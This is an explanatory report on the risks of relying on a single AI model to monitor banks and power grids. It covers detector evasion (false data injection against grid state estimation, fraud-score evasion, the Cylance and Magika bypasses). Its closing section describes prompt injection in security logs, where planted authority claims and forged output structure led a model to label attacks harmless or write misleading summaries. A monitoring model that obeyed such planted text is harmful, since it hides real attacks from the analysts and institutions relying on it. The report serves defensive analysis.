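# Relying on a single AI model for security monitoring of banks and power grids

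## What a security-monitoring model does in a bank or on a power grid

A security monitor checks records of activity and determines whether they show an attack. Banks use these systems to monitor payments, logins and network traffic. Power companies use them to monitor their office networks and their operational technology (OT), the computers that measure and control physical equipment such as breakers and turbines. Some monitors apply rules that a person wrote, while others use an AI model trained on past data. Relying on one such model to identify attacks raises the question of what happens when an attacker can influence its output.

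The role of a security-monitoring model in a bank or on a power grid depends on what data it receives, what it outputs, and what other software does with that output before a person sees it.

### One payment and one sensor reading

When a customer types a card number into a shop's website, the bank's systems record the amount, merchant, device and time of day. TechRadar's *Banks need to rethink resilience for the speed of an AI attack*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the payments company RS2, describes tools that sift thousands of signals for each payment, including how long the customer took to type the card number and sometimes the customer's social media activity. A model turns the signals into a single score, say 0.93 on a scale where 1 means near-certain fraud. If the bank has set its threshold at 0.90, the verdict is "fraud", and ordinary software then declines the payment,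 holds it, or raises an alarm for a person to examine.

The model supplies only the score, and someone at the bank chose the threshold of 0.90. Lowering it to 0.80 would catch more fraud but also turn away more honest customers. An attacker can get through with a score of 0.89, without breaking anything in this chain.

A voltage reading from a substation passes through several levels of a power company's network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes these levels using the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing industrial networks. The sensor is at level 0. It sends the reading to a local controller at level 1, and some modern controllers run a small pre-trained model that looks for anomalies on the spot. At level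 2, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings and displays them to operators, and a model there can look for early signs of equipment trouble. At level 3, a database called a historian stores past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks, where a model can look for threats by combining data exported from the lower levels with office-network data.

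At each stop, the model scores the reading much as it scores a payment. It compares the reading with what past data led it to expect and raises an alarm if the deviation is large enough. But an odd voltage may come from a failing transformer, a drifting sensor or an intruder feeding in false values, and the number alone is not enough to distinguish them. Acting automatically on the model's verdict also needs much more justification on a grid, because a wrongly opened breaker can black out a district, while a wrongly declined payment annoys a customer.

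### Numerical detectors and language models

The models in both examples are numerical detectors. They take in measurements, or features that software has computed from records, and output a score. Older research, such as Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, separates signature detection, which looks for patterns described in advance, from anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Signature detection catches known attacks quickly but has trouble with new ones. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but Axelsson noted that an attacker may gradually train the system to treat his activity as normal. Many current fraud scorers don't fit neatly into either category, since they learn from labelled examples of past fraud and generalise to similar cases.

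A language model occupies the same place in the pipeline but reads text, such as log lines, emails, scripts, and tickets from other tools. It writes its verdict in words, often with an explanation, and a surrounding program turns the words into a decision. Engineers usually build some randomness into these models' output, as CISA points out, so a model may give different verdicts on the same log. The model also receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, so an attacker who can write into a log or an email may be able to give it instructions, which a voltage reading would not allow.

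According to CISA, predictive models in a utility typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the OT network. CISA adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, where safety means physical safety. A language model therefore fits best in the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that receive alarms and respond to them. The number of alarms helps explain why a SOC would want one.

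### Why most alarms are false

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags as attacks. Neither tells an analyst what she wants to know when an alarm arrives, which is how likely it is that this alarm is real. For that she also needs the base rate, the share of all events that are hostile:

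P(attack | alarm) = (hostile share × detection rate) ÷ (hostile share × detection rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a bank sees 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are hostile, and its monitor detects 99% of attacks (a miss rate of 1%) with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day the monitor flags about 10 attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless events. Even with these low error rates, only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

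Improving detection hardly helps. Even if the model missed nothing, only about 1% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises that share to about 9%, and the rate has to fall to 0.001% before half the alarms are real. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer site with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. With perfect detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, only about 2% of alarms would be real. He had no experiments on how security staff cope with this, so he drew on studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

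In the example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 999,990 of the 1,000,000 events correctly. An attacker who silenced the monitor completely would therefore barely lower its overall accuracy, and a quiet day looks much the same whether or not the monitor works.

Real alarm queues are worse than the textbook case. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected from 2018 to 2022 by the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them related to attacks that succeeded. With nine staff, that was about 2,700 alerts per person on even the slowest day, though from 2020 software handled some of them automatically. This is one research centre with an unusually open network, so the exact figures will not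 carry over to a bank or a utility, but the imbalance between alerts and successful attacks probably will.

"False" alerts here include several kinds of event. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts as benign triggers, meaning the tool correctly matched a rule but the activity had a legitimate business explanation, and at least 27% as real attempts that failed. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports the same distinction from interviews with 21 SOC practitioners. One example was a correct alarm about an outdated Java version on an old system that the company had decided to keep. Whether such an event is harmless depends on facts about the company that never appear in the network traffic, which makes it hard for a model to learn from these records which alarms matter.

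Too many alarms can make a working detector ineffective. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, which had bought a $1.6 million malware-detection tool months earlier. The tool detected the malware, and Target's security operations center in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

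This is the case for adding a second model that reads the alarm queue and closes whatever looks harmless. It would give analysts real relief. But its job differs from the first model's, because it can mistakenly close an alarm that another tool correctly raised, and no person may ever see that alarm.

### Four ways to rely on one thing

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone lets an attack succeed or stops the service. Relying on one model can create such a part in four ways, and an organisation that avoids one of these can still be exposed to another.

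In the simplest case, a bank relies on one fraud model to score every payment. Nothing else examines the payments that score low, so the bank misses any fraud the model misses.

Reliance on one data feed is easier to overlook, since there may be several detectors. If they all read the same network log, they will all miss an attack that leaves no trace in it. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against their alert data, 4 could not have been detected from the network alerts, even by a better model. The trade magazine POWER describes the opposite problem, citing research from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks in which 75% of breaches had left signs in logs, but nobody acted on them because they were scattered across separate tools. It advises utilities to bring their monitoring together on one platform. This is reasonable for a company whose analysts cannot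 find those signs, but every detector then depends on that platform.

Five tools may raise alarms while only one component has the authority to block a payment, isolate a computer or release a file from quarantine. An attacker who controls that component's decision can ignore the five tools. The component can also be a team of people. At Target, the tool raised the alarm and the Bangalore team passed it on, but automatic deletion was switched off, so the response depended on one team in Minneapolis.

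Reliance on one underlying model is the hardest kind to see from inside an institution. A bank might buy an email filter, a fraud assistant and a log-reading tool from three vendors, all of which send their text to the same language model. The purchase records would list three products, yet an input that misleads the model in one of them may well mislead it in the others. Different models can also fail together, to a degree that researchers have measured. One proposed remedy is an orchestration layer, which is software that can pass work to different models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that such layers can reduce early dependency on a single model or vendor. They make it easier to replace a model after a failure is discovered, but they help less with a failure that nobody has noticed.

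### What banks and utilities run today

AI use is better documented in finance than on power grids. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI. Third parties supply 53% of the systems that matter most to the firms, and the three largest suppliers of models through programming interfaces account for 54% of the reported relationships with such suppliers. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that most of the detailed findings describe only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector.

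Of the 105 respondents, 80% had deployed AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Most agents make recommendations and leave the decision to a person. Only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin, and fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

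These figures cover all kinds of AI, and there is less evidence on security monitoring in particular. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) report in an International Monetary Fund note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, that AI tools play a growing part in defence, based on their contacts with financial institutions. The uses they list include spotting abnormal behaviour, uncovering account takeovers and payment fraud, and sorting alerts. Computer Weekly covered a survey of more than 1,500 finance executives by the software vendor Finastra, in which 71% said their firms were running or piloting AI for risk management and fraud detection, a figure that combines live use with pilots. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the trade body techUK, describes agents that detect fraud in real time in live contact centres.

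Most of the public record on utilities is guidance and sales material. CISA's list of "established and potential" uses does not distinguish between the two. A commentary in POWER by an executive of the security vendor Stellar Cyber describes AI systems that monitor office and control networks together and automatically isolate compromised devices. It names several utilities that attackers have broken into but does not name any that run such a system.

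Much of the 2026 news about AI and critical infrastructure concerns finding and fixing software flaws rather than monitoring. Under Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April, technology companies use a model called Claude Mythos Preview for this work. POWER reports thousands of finds, including a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Engineers do this work before an attack, and can reproduce a flaw and test the patch at their own pace. A monitoring model has to judge events as they happen, using evidence that the attacker has partly chosen, so success at finding flaws is little evidence that a model can monitor well. The grid model from US national laboratories that MeriTalk (2026) describes is also little evidence of this. It performs some computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, but it calculates the possible states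 of a grid and does not look for intruders.

None of these surveys, guidance documents and trade reports describes a bank or grid operator with one model as its only defense. This is mild reassurance at best, because companies rarely disclose what happens inside their security operations centers, as Yang and colleagues observe. A shared data feed or underlying model would be even harder to detect from outside.

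### Faster attacks and the pull towards automation

Operators have a strong reason to hand more of the work to models. Adrian and colleagues cite figures from the security vendor CrowdStrike on breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others on the network. The average fell by 65% in a year, to 29 minutes, and in extreme cases the move took seconds. POWER reports a claim by Amazon Web Services that AI-powered log analysis cut the time its security engineers spend on the task from an average of six hours to seven minutes. Both companies sell security products and benefit from such figures. Still, if the figures are roughly right, an engineer who needs six hours to analyze the logs will usually finish long after the intruder has reached other machines.

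Adrian and colleagues therefore call for "machine-speed defense" and, in the same passage, strong human oversight, which are hard to combine. Having a person approve every block adds minutes or hours, but without that person, the false alarms from the earlier example become a thousand blocked payments or disconnected computers a day. An operator can raise the threshold until automatic action becomes tolerable, which lets more attacks through, or have a second model filter the alarms first, which increases reliance on that model. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most SOCs preferred to avoid any automated decision that could disrupt the business. Breakout times have since shortened, so that preference is riskier now than it was in 2022.

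Control rooms have less freedom to let a model act on its own. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) unless a human is in the loop, and to keep a way to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. A utility can follow that advice on its control network and still let a model disconnect laptops in the head office, where a mistake means an employee loses an hour's work.

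## Disguising an attack so that a trained detector misses it

The fraudster whose payment scored 0.93 in the earlier example needs a version that scores below the bank's threshold of 0.90. A smaller amount, another merchant or a different hour of the day might be enough. Security researchers call this evasion, which means changing an attack so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless. Nobody tampers with the model, which scores the new payment as it would any other.

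The change also has to leave him with something worth stealing. A payment of one euro will probably score low, but he wanted a television. Researchers therefore write evasion as a constrained optimisation problem. Let x be the attack in the form the detector receives it, a list of numbers such as amount, hour and merchant type. Let δ be the change, s the model's score and τ the threshold. The attacker looks for the smallest δ that satisfies three conditions:

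- s(x + δ) < τ, so the detector lets the record through
- x + δ is a valid record that still does what the attacker wants
- δ = 0 in every field that the attacker cannot alter

The condition on the score depends only on the model and its threshold, while the other conditions depend on outside facts, such as what a payment network accepts and which fields a thief can change. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous evasion is arises because studies differ in how strictly they enforce these outside conditions.

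### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which gives how much a small change in each field affects the score. He then changes the fields that lower the score fastest and repeats until the record passes.

An attacker without a copy of the detector can submit attempts and watch which ones succeed. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents an attack of this kind that needs only the model's decisions. It targets models that read tabular data, meaning records with named columns, such as payments. The attacker can also train a similar model and try whatever misleads it on the real one. This works better the more alike the two models are.

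*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a card thief can test a payment only by making it, and that he may lose the card if the payment is refused. He chooses the amount and may know some fixed facts about the card, but the bank's model also uses features computed from the past transactions of the card and the shop's terminal, which he usually cannot see. However, his payments don't have to look normal to a person, as a doctored photograph does, because investigators look only at the few payments that the system flags.

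### The residual test and its blind spot

The clearest example of evasion comes from power grids, and the detector in it is a formula that engineers used long before machine learning. A control centre cannot measure everything it wants to know about a grid, so it estimates the grid's state from many imperfect meters. In the simplified "DC" model of power flow, the relationship is linear:

z = Hx + e

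Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables (voltage angles, in this model), and e is measurement error. H is a matrix that engineers derive from the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines. There are usually more meters than unknowns, so the software picks the estimate x̂ that fits all the readings best, by least squares. It then works out what the meters should have read if x̂ were right, and compares:

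r = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The residual, r, is the square root of the summed squared differences. If r exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data. The choice of τ determines how often false alarms occur. If meter errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, r² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so an operator who accepts false alarms on 5% of clean readings can look up the matching τ.

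Suppose a system has three meters and one unknown, the state, with H = (1, 1, 2), so the third meter measures something that is always twice the state. If the true state is 10 and the meters are perfect, they read 10, 10 and 20. With two more meters than unknowns (m − n = 2), a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.45.

| Readings | Estimate | Residual | Alarm at 2.45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 20 (honest) | 10 | 0 | no |
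| 13, 10, 20 (first meter raised by 3) | 10.5 | 2.74 | yes |
| 13, 13, 26 (all three raised consistently) | 13 | 0 | no |
| 13, 13, 20 (third meter out of reach) | 11 | 3.46 | yes |

An attacker who raises one meter by 3 sets off the alarm and shifts the estimate by only 0.5. If the attacker raises all three in the proportions of H, the estimate is wrong by 3 and the residual is exactly zero, as it would be with perfect meters. The altered readings pass the test because it measures only whether the readings agree with one another.

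Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this holds for any grid in the linear model. Suppose the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors he would like to see in the estimate. The least-squares estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the expected readings move by Hc, exactly as much as the actual readings did. The difference between them is unchanged:

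‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

Readings that passed before will pass again, whatever c is. Tightening the threshold does not help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

The attacker may not need to control many meters either. In the full journal version, published in 2011, Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids. On a grid with 300 buses (the nodes where lines meet) and 1,122 meters, inserting a chosen error into one state variable required controlling only 10 meters in most cases. Each state variable affects only the meters near it, so an attacker can keep the false readings consistent by changing only those meters.

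They acknowledged that the attack is difficult to carry out. The attacker has to know H, which changes with maintenance and outages and which normally only the control centre has. He also has to alter readings from meters that are often inside guarded substations. The DC model becomes inaccurate on large grids, and an experienced operator may notice that something is wrong. These difficulties don't restore the residual test as a defence, but they mean that the attacker has to succeed at another break-in first.

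### Detectors that learn what false readings look like

A false reading of the form Hc can still be unusual. If the state in the three-meter example has stayed between 9 and 11 for years, readings of 13, 13 and 26 are consistent with one another but unlike past readings. A model trained on old readings can detect that. The attacker then has to make a smaller change, such as a false state of 10.8, or find a combination of readings that the model happens to accept.

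Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, simulated both the attack and a defense against it on grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. Their basic detector is a neural network trained on 5,000 legitimate sets of readings and 5,000 sets carrying false data of the form Hc. The attacker has complete knowledge of the detector. He starts with false data that already passes the residual test and looks for the smallest further change that makes the detector classify the readings as legitimate. This change also has the form Hc, so it does not alter the residual, and it affects only meters he already controls.

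The researchers then gave the network four standard protections, two of them forms of adversarial training, in which the builder disguises attacks against his own model and trains it to recognise them. When the attacker kept up with the latest version of the model, the network caught none of the disguised attacks on any of the three grids, whichever protection it had. On ordinary data, the same detectors classified between 89.5% and 98.9% of cases correctly. An operator who checked only those figures would not know that a knowledgeable attacker could get through every time.

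The zero is slightly weaker evidence against the detector than it seems. The attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change and searches until it finds one that works, so the result shows that the attacker could evade the detector every time, but not how much he had to give up to do so. As the false data got larger, he had to depart further from his original plan or accept a weaker attack to hide it.

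Chen and colleagues propose to keep changing what the attacker needs to know. The operator uses devices on the power lines to alter the lines' reactance, which changes H, and replaces the single network with a pool of ten that vote, retraining them for each new setting. This caught more than 99% of the disguised attacks. On the 14-bus grid, it raised the cost of running the generators by 0.1%, compared with 1.6% for changing the lines enough to detect the attacks without the pool.

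The comparison favours the moving defence, though, because the attacker who beat the four standard protections had up-to-date knowledge, while the one who lost to the moving defence was using the old line settings and the old model. The 99% figure supports only the conclusion that outdated knowledge is of little use to an attacker. A real attacker's knowledge would be outdated only if the settings changed faster than he could learn them, and the researchers rely on earlier work suggesting that a change every few hours is enough. All the data came from a simulator.

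Some newer attacks don't need H. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who train a generative model on a grid's past readings until it can produce plausible false ones. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on test grids of up to 118 buses, often by feeding the generator live measurements or information about the current state. Instead of the grid's configuration, the attacker needs a long record of its data and often a live feed, which are also hard to get. The paper proposes detecting the false readings by their lack of random noise, since they contain less of it than real meter readings do. This is useful for now, but a forger who reads the paper would try to fix the flaw.

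### What a fraudster can actually change

Studies of fraud models used to borrow their methods from image recognition, where an attacker can slightly change any pixel. But most small changes to a payment or loan application produce nonsense. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The monthly instalment on a loan must also match the amount, interest rate and term. A borrower can misstate his income but cannot edit his file at the credit bureau.

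The researchers attacked the same neural networks under increasingly realistic conditions. At first the attack could change any field, and afterwards they discarded the records that broke the data's rules. Then they repaired each record during the attack to keep it valid, for instance by recalculating the instalment after every step. Finally, they also froze every field the attacker could not control. The table gives the average number of valid records whose classification changed.

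| Data | Invalid records thrown out afterwards | Records kept valid during the attack | Attacker-controlled fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A bank that ran the first test on its loan model would wrongly conclude that the model was almost immune, since fewer than four attacks survived. So few survived because the attack rarely produced valid records. When it was made to follow the rules for them from the start, it changed about 2,800 verdicts in a test set of roughly 27,000 loans.

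For online payments, the realistic limits helped the bank. Freezing the fields that a fraudster cannot reach cut the successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3, in a test set of about 12,000. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast with the loan model to that model's heavy reliance on information that borrowers report themselves, whereas the payment model relied on fields that the institution computes and the customer never touches.

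Two details make the loan result less alarming. The count includes any change of verdict, so some of the 2,832 may be good loans that the model switched to classifying as bad. The loan model was also barely better than guessing before any attack, which made its verdicts easy to change. Zeng and colleagues report a PR-AUC, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones, of 0.308 for the loan model before the attack, while random guessing would score about 0.20 on the same data.

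Lunghi and colleagues tested how quickly a fraudster could learn by trial and error which payments a detector lets through. Their program makes up the fields that a fraudster controls, submits the payment, and adjusts according to whether it was accepted. In the hardest version of their simulated payments, the program could not see the history of either the card or the terminal. Against a neural network, 80% of its first 300 frauds succeeded, and 97% of its first 4,000. Against a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the figures were 24% and 28%. Both models already missed 18% to 19% of ordinary frauds, so the program did only slightly better than ordinary fraud against the random forest.

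If a thief loses a card with every refusal, his first 300 attempts use up about 60 cards against the neural network and about 228 against the forest. A criminal with a large batch of stolen numbers might accept losing 60. The experiment favors the thief in one respect, because the researchers balanced the data so that fraud was as common as honest payment. A model trained on such data separates fraud from honest payment at a different threshold than one trained on data with a handful of frauds per million payments.

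Neither study shows that tree-based models are safe in general, and random forests and XGBoost are different tree-based methods. On the loan data, Zeng and colleagues also ran an attack that needs no access to the model's internals. It changed 290 of XGBoost's verdicts, compared with 2,797 of the neural network's. On the online payments, the same attack, when allowed to produce invalid records, damaged XGBoost's ranking more than the network's, lowering PR-AUC to 0.037 for XGBoost and 0.109 for the network.

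### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed how to disguise malicious programs from a commercial antivirus product. The product, made by Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. Skylight analysed it and found that the model was strongly biased towards scoring files as harmless if they resembled a certain video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms on them. Skylight appended text strings from the game to malicious programs. The programs still ran, and the model scored most of them as harmless.

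Skylight claims, in an account partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that it succeeded with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that tracks software flaws, put the reported rate at about 85% in its public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Cylance's internal tests found a rate of 50%. The CERT Coordination Center considered the gap unimportant because even at 50%, an attacker could find a file that worked with little effort.

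Cylance objected to Skylight's phrase "universal bypass". It also had a fair complaint that Skylight had published without telling it first, as Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Within three days Cylance had sent customers an update that added checks for tampered features, trained the model to notice when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company called the flaw "fully remediated".

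The CERT Coordination Center disagreed. It expected the update to stop Skylight's strings from working and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It classed the flaw as an instance of a general weakness in machine learning and advised customers to keep other kinds of detection running. I find no reason in the later research to think this assessment was too pessimistic.

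### Do real attackers work this way?

Many security practitioners consider laboratory evasion a side issue. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues from evidence in practice that attackers use simple tactics, while researchers publish increasingly elaborate ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detectors. An outsider has no copy of the model and no convenient way to query it, and cannot set the features of network traffic at will because they depend closely on one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that frequent retraining makes evasion harder still. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world"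 cases and discounts some because academics carried them out without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same for gain.

The zero detection rate on the simulated grids depends on the attacker knowing the current model, the current H and the current readings. Very few people could be in that position, which is a good argument against treating the worst laboratory numbers as forecasts.

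It is a weaker argument for ignoring evasion, because simple tactics also evade detectors. *A No-Defense Defense* itself names blind changes, made without knowing or querying the model, as the most practical threat. Cylance's case shows that not every attacker needs the skill, because one firm did the difficult analysis and anyone could then have appended the strings.

Payment records also contain the simple version, which doesn't require a gradient. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examines 2,880 annotated payment histories, some of which show users changing cards or devices after a refusal. In one history, the user switched to a new card on the same device after the first refusal, then changed both card and device after the second. In a cluster of 374 histories dominated by this pattern, the median gap between a refusal and the next adjustment was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere. The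 short gap is a clue for the bank, but an ambiguous one, because the pattern also appears in legitimate histories, as honest customers tend to try another card when one fails at the checkout.

The assumption that outsiders have no copy of the model can also fail. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Gmail, which used a Google model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters as the version in Gmail, so anyone could have studied it. The researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats by changing 13 bytes in each file, without breaking the files.

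Magika determines which scanner checks a file, not whether the file is malicious, and a scanner for Windows programs is of little use on a PDF. With Google's permission, the researchers delivered a malicious PDF to their own Gmail account, but they first had to get it past signature checks and separate rules about file names. Those rules would have stopped or rerouted a less careful attempt. Google has since deployed a hardened model and keeps its parameters private. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against this model 20% of the time.

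### What the defences cost

Adversarial training is the most common protection for models of tabular data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counts 18 studies that use it. According to the review, its main drawback is that models trained to resist disguised attacks tend to get worse at ordinary cases.

Zeng and colleagues found that it worked best of the defences they tried on their neural networks. When the attacker could change only the fields he controls, it raised the loan model's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about its level before the attack. The gains on payments were smaller, from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online data and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated data. A simpler defence, trimming extreme values before the model reads them, did not help the loan model and made both payment models worse.

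Differences between the attackers help explain the contrast between these gains and the zeros on the power grid. Zeng and colleagues limited the size of the change and trained the model on attacks of the same size and kind as those in the test. Chen and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the trained model and keep searching. Adversarial training seems to make evasion harder for an attacker with limited resources, but to do little against one who can study the trained model and put in more effort.

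The effect of adversarial training on false alarms is poorly documented. Chen and colleagues report overall accuracy on a mix of legitimate readings and ordinary false data, and their adversarially trained detectors got between 1.1% and 10.5% of those cases wrong. If the error rate was the same for both kinds of reading, even the best detector would raise 11,000 false alarms per million legitimate readings. The bank in the earlier example was already struggling with a thousand. The comparison does not include a detector without adversarial training, so it does not show how many of these errors the training caused, which a utility would want to know before using such a detector.

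Operators can also protect some of the measurements. In the three-meter example, an attacker who cannot alter the third meter's reading cannot falsify the other two consistently, because any shift in the state would also have to show up in the third. This adds no false alarms, because the operator doesn't move the threshold. Chen and colleagues mention tamper-proof controllers, encryption and independent measuring units, but describe the capital costs as high.

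Even with the third meter protected, an attacker can introduce a small error undetected, because the test has to tolerate ordinary measurement noise. Liu and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit this tolerance. With the threshold at 2.45, an attacker who raises the first two meters' readings together can shift the estimate by about 0.7 without triggering the alarm, if the meters are otherwise perfect. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% requires raising the threshold to 3.03, which increases the possible shift to about 0.9. Both shifts are far smaller than the unlimited error an attacker could introduce by controlling all three meters.

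A bank's counterpart to the protected meter is a field that the customer cannot write to, such as a risk score computed from months of past behaviour. The drop from 93.7 successes to 4.3 on the online payments suggests how much such fields can help. They protect best against a thief who has just bought a stolen card number. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes account warming, in which someone builds up routine-looking activity before misusing an account. That activity gradually becomes part of the history that the bank later relies on.

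## Hidden instructions that change a language model's verdict

A fraudster who wants to get past a numerical detector has to change the attack until its score drops. If the monitor is a language model, he may be able to leave the attack unchanged and add a few words to the material the model reads, such as an instruction to call the event harmless. Planting text for the model to treat as an instruction is called prompt injection. The model may well ignore the planted text, but nothing in the way language models work guarantees that it will.

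### One stream of text

Suppose a bank has a language model sort the entries in its web server's log. A program assembles a prompt from the bank's instructions, the log entry and a list of permitted answers. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates which token is most likely to come next, given every token so far. The text it adds to the sequence is its verdict. The bank wrote some of the tokens in the prompt and a stranger on the internet wrote others, but the model uses them all in the same calculation.

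Databases have a similar problem. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a command in the database language SQL, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never runs the text.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting an equivalent remedy for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a model does not distinguish data from instructions, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can mark the data, train the model to prioritize its instructions, or scan for injections, but each of these methods adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and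 that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument is about guarantees. A model that ignored planted text 9,999 times in 10,000 would still lack a firm boundary between instructions and data, but a bank might reasonably accept it. Only testing can show whether real monitors come close to that rate.

### Attackers write part of the log

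A security monitor routinely reads text written by attackers, whereas in most other uses of language models an attacker has to plant text in a web page or document and hope that a model reads it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that many fields in a security log contain whatever the sender chose to write, including the web address requested and the username tried. The attacker needs no password or access to the logging system, and a single request can carry both the attack and text meant to make it look harmless. When the monitor examines a phishing page or a malicious file, the attacker controls everything it reads.

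Researchers tested how much hidden instructions matter, using 48 combinations of planted text, defence and task. In each, GPT-4o mini, an older small model from OpenAI, read 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection or password guessing. The researchers added text to one field of every malicious entry. Depending on the task, the model had to label each entry, summarise it, or recommend a response.

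The planted text took four forms: direct commands to ignore the earlier instructions, similar commands made to look like encoded data, false claims of authority presented as coming from someone on the security team, and forged text that imitated the layout of the monitoring system's own output.

Neither blunt commands nor commands disguised as encoded data ever got an attack labelled harmless, with or without defences. The other two kinds were much more effective. The table gives the share of malicious entries on which they succeeded.

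| Defence | False authority: attack labelled harmless | Forged structure: summary corrupted | Forged structure: model advises no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 10% |

No defence is best in every column. With about 120 malicious entries per combination, the margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points either way, so the difference between 15% and 22% may be chance. The rise from 15% to 33% when the researchers restricted the model's answers is probably too large to be chance. They suggest that the false claim has already influenced the model by the time it answers, and that restricting its answers then leads to more "benign" verdicts. They did not test this explanation, and it is a little odd, because the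 permitted labels included "suspicious".

The corrupted summaries are more worrying than the wrong labels because they are harder to notice. Without defences, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nothing needed doing, yet none of them contained an explicit "benign" label. A program that checked the output for that label would have found nothing wrong, and neither would an analyst who read the summary instead of the log.

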